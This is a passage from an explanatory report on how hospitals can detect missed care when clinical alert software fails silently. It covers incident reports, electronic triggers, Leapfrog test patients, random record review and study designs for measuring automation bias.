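Even when the correction is legitimate, a few cases can change the result substantially. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%. If they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had examined 122 of the 435 participants and found no cases that the test had missed. One missed case would have reduced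 the figure to 70%.

The method is more reliable when researchers have found a reasonable number of missed cases. Cronin and Vickers also examined a large study of heart scans with 32 false negatives. The corrected sensitivity was 65%, and changing the number of false negatives to 25 or 40 moved it only to 68% or 62%. De Groot and colleagues recommend correction even when few results are missing. Both papers support checking some of the patients who tested negative, which for clinical software means patients who triggered no alert.

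### What reports can establish

A good report can establish that a particular failure happens. If a vendor claims that its interaction alert always appears, one confirmed case in which it did not appear refutes the claim, regardless of how many other cases went unreported.

Reports can also establish a minimum. Once the invented hospital has removed duplicates and confirmed each case, its 18 reports prove that clinicians made at least 18 omission errors that year, though automation bias may not have caused all of them. That minimum can be enough to act on. If 18 patients are known to have missed a safety check, the hospital has reason to repair the software whether the true number is 18 or 9,000.

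The absence of reports establishes very little about how common omission errors are. If each error has a 0.2% chance of leading to a report, independently of the others, then 300 errors have a 55% chance of producing no reports. It would take about 1,500 errors to make at least one report 95% likely.

The best argument for collecting incident reports is that they show how things go wrong. Jabin argues that serious failures of health IT are often too rare and unpredictable for researchers to observe as they happen, and that some appear only after staff start using the software in routine care. Reports written afterwards may be one of the few practical sources of evidence. Jabin recommends tracing each incident through the stages of a patient's care to find where the problem began, how it spread and where someone might have caught it. For an omission error, this could show, for example, that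 three people in succession had relied on the same alert.

Staff may know about a wide range of problems even when they report few of them. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* found that interviews with hospital staff identified the same types of medication error as a more laborious review of records. Many of the errors staff described were ones that "could" or "might" happen, or near misses involving other people. The match between the two methods suggests that staff accounts can reveal the kinds of error a system produces. It is weaker evidence about faults that leave no trace in the record, because the record review could have missed those too.

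de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals Using Incident-Reporting Systems*, combined incident reports with patients' complaints and reviews of deaths. Using several sources should reveal more kinds of failure. It does not by itself produce a rate, because each source has its own unknown chance of including an event.

Jabin does not claim a rate or treat the selected incidents as exhaustive or representative. Analysts using its method deliberately select cases that are likely to be informative, may add incidents from interviews that nobody had formally reported, and stop collecting when further cases are unlikely to teach them much. This is a sensible way to study mechanisms, but the proportion of omission errors in such a collection would partly reflect what the analysts were looking for.

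The method could help researchers study automation bias, but it would not solve the attribution problem. Jabin gives five criteria for deciding that an incident involved health IT, including missing information and an influence on a clinical decision. None concerns what the clinician would have done without the software. Aviation researchers have faced the same limit, since the reports of poor monitoring in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate...* include no comparison with crews flying without automation.

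### When the number of reports rises

Suppose the invented hospital teaches its staff to recognise a missing alert and encourages them to report it. Staff begin to check more for themselves, and omission errors fall by a third, from 9,000 a year to 6,000. They also recognise more of the remaining errors, so the chance that an error is reported rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. Reports therefore double, from 18 a year to 36. A manager who judged the training by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that it had doubled the number of errors.

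Publicity can increase the number of reports even when the number of errors stays the same, which drug safety researchers call notoriety bias. *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* gives the example of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis that can lead to a serious brain infection. The infection received intense coverage, which probably made doctors more likely to report it. A hospital that introduces an AI tool and urges staff to watch for its mistakes should expect more reports about that tool than about equally unreliable older software.

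Reports may also rise because more patients are affected, for example after a software update breaks an important alert. Incident dates can help show whether a rise is real. When staff discover an old fault, they may file reports about patients from earlier years, so reports could peak just as the hospital repairs the software. Counting incidents by the date they happened, instead of the date someone reported them, would remove that false peak. To learn whether staff had also become better at noticing new errors, the hospital would need a count that does not depend on staff.

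## How can missed problems be found without waiting for a report?

To count problems without relying on staff reports, hospitals have to start from the patients or the software. They can search their records for care that never happened, test the live system with invented patients, review a sample of cases in which no alert appeared, or plant faults in a simulation. They can also question staff and patients directly, or study what happened to patients after a reminder failed.

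### Searching records for missing care

An electronic trigger is an automated search of patient records for signs that something may have gone wrong. It can search every record, whereas reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool read only a sample. The triggers most relevant to omission errors search for care that should have been given but was not. For example, a trigger can flag patients whose stool test found blood but who have no record of a colonoscopy or other follow-up within a set time.

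In *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues (2024) ran triggers of this kind at 11 US veterans' hospitals over 26 months. They found no timely follow-up on record for 1,286 of 5,130 abnormal results that could indicate colorectal cancer (25%) and 2,436 of 7,314 suspicious chest images (33%). Nobody had to notice or report a missed result. The researchers did not read the charts to confirm the misses, so some of these patients may have refused a colonoscopy or had one elsewhere.

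The hospitals were in a trial of an improvement programme with coaching and monthly group calls. Together they made 47 changes, such as filtering out unimportant notifications, but follow-up did not measurably improve. The estimated change was −0.8 percentage points for colorectal results (95% confidence interval −6.9 to 5.3) and 0.4 points for chest images (−5.2 to 5.9). These intervals are consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. Even when a trigger identifies the patients to call, staff still have to call them.

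The main burden is reviewing the flagged records. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 288 emergency visits that two triggers had flagged. They found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 11.0% of cases where the patient went home and needed admission within 72 hours, and in 18.6% of cases where the patient moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours. At about five minutes a record, one reviewer would need about 45 minutes to find each one in the first group and 27 minutes in the second.

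Other triggers are more accurate or much less accurate. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* reports that reviewers confirmed 76 missed opportunities among 2,937 flagged records (2.6%), though they dismissed most of the records without reading them in detail. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2018), a review of 11 hospital studies, reports that the share of flags that identified real harm ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 40%.

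Language models can reduce how much physicians have to read. Marks and colleagues tested six models. They estimated that screening out unlikely cases with the best model for each trigger would have cut review time from 24 hours to 12.2 while keeping at least 80% of the missed diagnoses. They chose the cut-offs using the same cases, so the screen would probably do worse on new records. Its errors can also go unnoticed, because physicians never see the cases it wrongly discards. Agreement with physicians was a poor guide to choosing a model. GPT-5 mini agreed with them most often, probably because it rarely called anything a miss, but it found only one of the 18 missed diagnoses among the intensive care transfers.

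A trigger can find only the omissions that somebody thought to search for. Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024) make this point about rules built on prior assumptions in *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*. A trigger can also share a fault with the software it checks. If a search for amiodarone patients without a thyroid test had used the same outdated drug code as the Boston reminder, it would have missed the same patients. Building the search from a separate source, such as the pharmacy's own records, would be safer.

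A flag also does not show why the care is missing. The doctor may have overridden an alert, or the alert may never have appeared. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* describes one largely preventable and relatively unexplored cause, the failure of a positive result to get from the laboratory to the doctor who ordered the test. To find possible omission errors, a hospital would have to match the flagged patients against its alert logs and pick out those for whom no alert appeared.

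### Running test patients through the live system

Testers can use invented patients to check whether an alert appears when it should. The best-known test of this kind belongs to the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospitals on safety.

1. The hospital downloads 10 to 14 invented patients, with ages, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them into its live record system.

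2. A prescriber orders a set list of drugs for them. Experts based almost all the dangerous orders on real cases of injury or death. The list also includes harmless orders, to catch hospitals that claim a warning for everything.

3. The prescriber records every warning or block that appears.

4. The score is the share of dangerous orders that produced a correct response, leaving out any drug the hospital does not offer.

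Most hospitals finish the test in two to three hours, according to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020). The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, and has since reached about 75%. To meet the standard in the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), prescribers at an adult or general hospital must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through its software, which must warn about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. A hospital can therefore meet the standard with software that gives no warning for two in five of these errors. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met the standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018.

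Many of the missing alerts result from how hospitals set up their software. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a commercial drug database with every alert switched on, then compared its scores with those of hospitals using the same database.

| Type of danger | Database with every alert on | Hospital average, 2018 |
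|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Interaction between drugs | 100% | 78.0% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

Individual hospitals scored from 24.2% to 100%, and their choice of record system explained almost none of the variation. In 2024, the 16 hospitals in one health system scored from 26% to 89%, although they all used the same record system and drug database. A vendor's own tests are therefore weak evidence of what a doctor will see on a particular ward.

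The 94% is not a sensible target, since few doctors would tolerate every possible alert. Two of the five authors work for the company that makes the database, and the company has an interest in showing that the gaps arise after hospitals buy it. Even so, the wide differences between hospitals with the same products are hard to explain any other way.

The test does not distinguish a broken alert from one that the hospital deliberately switched off. The difference matters for repairs, but in either case a doctor who does not know that the alert is not working can mistakenly rely on it. The test also cannot show whether doctors catch the danger without an alert. Classen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each five-point increase in score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions, but hospitals with good software may be safer for other reasons too.

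Leapfrog's test covers prescribing for inpatients, so it would not have included the outpatient thyroid reminder. If a hospital tests once a year, a fault that begins the day after a test can go undetected until the next one, almost a year later. Hospitals could write test patients for their own rules and run them after every software update, but they would need to create new ones each time. In Boston, a test patient created before the drug's code changed would have kept the old code and passed.

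Co and colleagues recommend similar tests, at least yearly, for AI tools used in ordering drugs, because differences in local data can affect how the tools perform. A language model would need to be tested on more than one wording of each patient's case, since its answer may change with the wording.

### Reviewing cases in which no alert appeared

A random review can find problems nobody thought to test for. The hospital picks visits at random from those in which the software gave no alert, and clinicians read each record to see whether the doctor missed something. The hospital can also count how many of these visits were fine, which it can't learn from incident reports.

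Suppose reviewers read 300 such cases and find no misses. If the true miss rate were 1%, each case would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 300 were clean would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate well above 1% is therefore unlikely, but a rate of about 1% is still possible. The rule of three generalizes this calculation. After *n* cases with no events, the upper 95% limit on the rate *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

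Drug safety specialists use the same rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favors it over voluntary reporting rates for judging how common a side effect is when the side effect was discovered only after the drug's launch.

A rate of 1% can mean many patients. The table assumes a hospital with 50,000 silent visits a year and five minutes to read each record, as in the study by Marks and colleagues.

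| Cases reviewed, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate | Missed problems a year at that rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 250 hours |

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognised only 70%, the limit after 300 cases with no misses found would rise from 1% to about 1.4%.

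Random review is also an inefficient way to find rare dangers. If only 200 of the 50,000 visits involved amiodarone, a random sample of 300 visits would include about one of them. Reading all 200 would take 17 hours and would show much more about thyroid monitoring but nothing about other problems. A sensible compromise is to sample more heavily from patients on high-risk drugs and keep a smaller random sample of everyone else.

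Reviewers can also check a trigger by reading some of the records it did not flag. *Development and validation of trigger tools in primary care* describes a trigger for patients with very high blood sugar who had no repeat test. Clinicians reviewed flagged and unflagged records without knowing which were which, so the team could estimate how many cases the trigger missed.

Reviewers can see that a test is overdue, but they cannot see a symptom that the doctor never asked about. When they do find a missed problem, they cannot tell whether the doctor would have caught it without the software.

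### Planting faults in a simulation

A hospital could count even the misses that nobody notices by planting faults, as Lyell and colleagues did. It could copy its record system to a training server and have its doctors work through invented cases. In some cases the alerts would work, in some a particular alert would be missing, and in the rest the doctors would know that no software was checking. The hospital should not add a false alert to the cases with a missing one, because that combination made it impossible to measure the effect of the missing alert alone in Lyell and colleagues' experiment.

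The number of participants needed depends on how often they miss problems. A hospital would need about 42 cases in each condition, assuming a different doctor for each case, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in misses from 49% to 78%, as in that experiment. It would need about 435 in each condition to detect an increase from 5% to 10%, which might be more realistic for experienced prescribers. Few hospitals could spare that many doctors, and those who took part would know that no real patient was at risk.

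Planting the fault in the live system would solve the second problem, but it would be unethical to switch off a working safety alert to see who notices.

### Asking staff and patients

Asking people directly takes little effort and reaches those who would not file a report. Schwappach and colleagues believe physicians in the Swiss survey were more willing to describe incidents because their employers could not identify them. One respondent described a "culture of silence" about the record system at their hospital.

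Staff might recall a missing alert if asked a more specific question than the survey's: "In the past month, did you find an overdue test or a dangerous prescription that you would have expected the computer to flag?" Newcomers may be especially worth asking. In Switzerland, physicians with less than a year's experience of their record system were more likely to describe an incident. They may have had more trouble with unfamiliar software, but a doctor who has just moved from another hospital may also remember an alert that the new hospital lacks.

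Patients can answer a simpler question, such as when they last had a thyroid test, without knowing anything about the software. The hospital can then compare their answers with the monitoring schedule. Asking patients would also identify tests done elsewhere, which a search of the hospital's records would miss, but some patients will not remember which blood tests they have had.

Hospitals can also tell patients what care to expect, so that someone on amiodarone can ask about an overdue thyroid test, as patients in Spokane asked about their missing scans. But more information does not guarantee better follow-up. In the trial by Zubkoff and colleagues, 10 of the 11 hospitals gave patients more access to their results, with no measurable improvement overall.

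### Studying what happened after a reminder failed

A hospital can use a failed reminder to measure automation bias in real care. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

1. Establish when the reminder failed and which patients it affected.

2. Run the corrected rule on the old records, using only the information that was available on each date.

3. List the patients who should have had a reminder, and contact any who still need the test.

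4. Count how many received the test anyway within 60 days of the missing reminder.

5. Make the same count for patients whose reminder still worked.

6. Run the rule on records from before the reminder existed, and count again.

Suppose there are 400 patients in each group.

| Group | Tested within 60 days | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder failed | 160 (40%) | 240 (60%) |
| Reminder worked | 280 (70%) | 120 (30%) |
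| Before the reminder existed | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |

Doctors missed 30% of tests when the reminder worked, 60% when it failed, and 50% when they had no reminder. Losing a useful prompt therefore accounts for 20 points of the 30-point difference between a working and a failed reminder. Automation bias could explain the other 10 points, the excess omission rate. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3 to 17 points.

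If doctors had instead missed 50% of tests after the failure, the miss rate would still have been 20 points higher than with the working reminder, but there would have been no sign of automation bias. Only data from before the reminder existed can separate automation bias from the loss of the reminder's help.

*The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* (Steele, Eisert and colleagues, 2005) studied alerts about laboratory tests linked to particular drugs. For the first 17 weeks, the software checked the rules without showing doctors any alerts. According to *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, a summary of the study, doctors ordered the linked tests 39% of the time in that period and 51% once the alerts appeared. If the alerts had later failed unnoticed and the rate had fallen to 30%, the 9-point drop below the original 39% would have suggested automation bias.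 Any hospital introducing a new reminder could collect a baseline in the same way.

*Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* used another part of the design, a comparison group that kept its alert. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, deliberately removed a warning about giving certain antibiotics to patients with penicillin allergy in Southern California but kept it in Northern California. Doctors who know a warning is gone have no reason to rely on it, so a study of a deliberate removal is a poor test of automation bias.

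### What else could explain the difference?

Monitoring may have changed between the period before the reminder and the period of its failure, which may be years apart. Suppose new guidelines had made doctors more careful, so that by the time of the failure they would have missed only 45% of tests if they had never had the reminder. The excess omission rate would then be 15 points, not 10. If doctors had become busier instead, comparing the two periods would overstate automation bias.

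Non-randomised studies may overstate how much alerts improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that 8 of 13 randomised trials reported better prescribing, compared with 50 of 56 studies that measured prescribing before and after alerts were introduced or followed trends over time. Publication bias and differences between the alerts could explain part of that gap, but improvements that would have happened without the alerts probably contributed.

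The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences analysis, which the Kaiser researchers used. The hospital would choose a similar test that never had a reminder and measure how that test's miss rate changed over the same years. If the rate fell by 5 points, the hospital would assume thyroid monitoring had also improved by 5 points and adjust the baseline. The assumption may be wrong, but trends from several earlier years would help check it.

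Differences between patients also make comparisons difficult. In Boston, the thyroid reminder still worked for patients who had started amiodarone before the code changed. They had been on the drug longer than the patients it missed, so their doctors may have been more used to monitoring them. The hospital could compare patients of similar age and with similar illnesses in the same clinics, but nobody who started the drug after the change had a working reminder. The lead reminder would be easier to study because it failed only for two-year-olds, so researchers could compare how testing changed at each age.

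A less obvious bias comes from looking only at patients who are already overdue. Before the reminder existed, careful doctors may have ordered the test at 11 months, so the list of overdue patients would consist mostly of forgetful doctors' patients. Once there was a reminder, careful doctors might wait for it, and their patients would join the list. The miss rate before the reminder would then look too high, hiding some of the automation bias. The hospital can avoid this by following every patient who starts the drug and counting how many have had a test by 14 months.

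Even a careful version of the study could not show whether doctors missed the test because they relied on the reminder or because they did not know the monitoring schedule. A doctor who trained with the reminder may never have learned the schedule, and would then miss the test however closely they checked the screen.

### Improving the reports themselves

Schwappach and colleagues have not tested their proposed report button. If the problem were an omission error, the button's screenshot would show an ordinary screen. An attached technical log would be more useful if it recorded which rules the software checked and why each one produced no alert. A single report could then lead an analyst straight to an outdated drug code. For a language model, the log should include the question, the full answer and the model's version, because the same question may later produce a different answer.

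A simpler change would be to ask on every medication or laboratory incident form whether the reporter would have expected a computer warning. Reporters would not need to suspect the software before choosing a category, and analysts could find these cases without reading every account.

A hospital could test either change by introducing it on some wards first. It should use triggers or record review to count missed problems on all the wards, then compare wards by the share of those problems that appears in incident reports, not just by the number of reports.

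Regulators can also require hospitals to check their software. Since 2022, the US agency that runs Medicare has required hospitals to confirm each year that they have reviewed a set of safety guides that includes the Leapfrog test. Co and colleagues want every hospital to take the test at least once a year and report the result. They cite evidence that hospitals score better after taking it several times. Part of that improvement may come from learning the test, and hospitals that keep taking it may already be more committed to safety.
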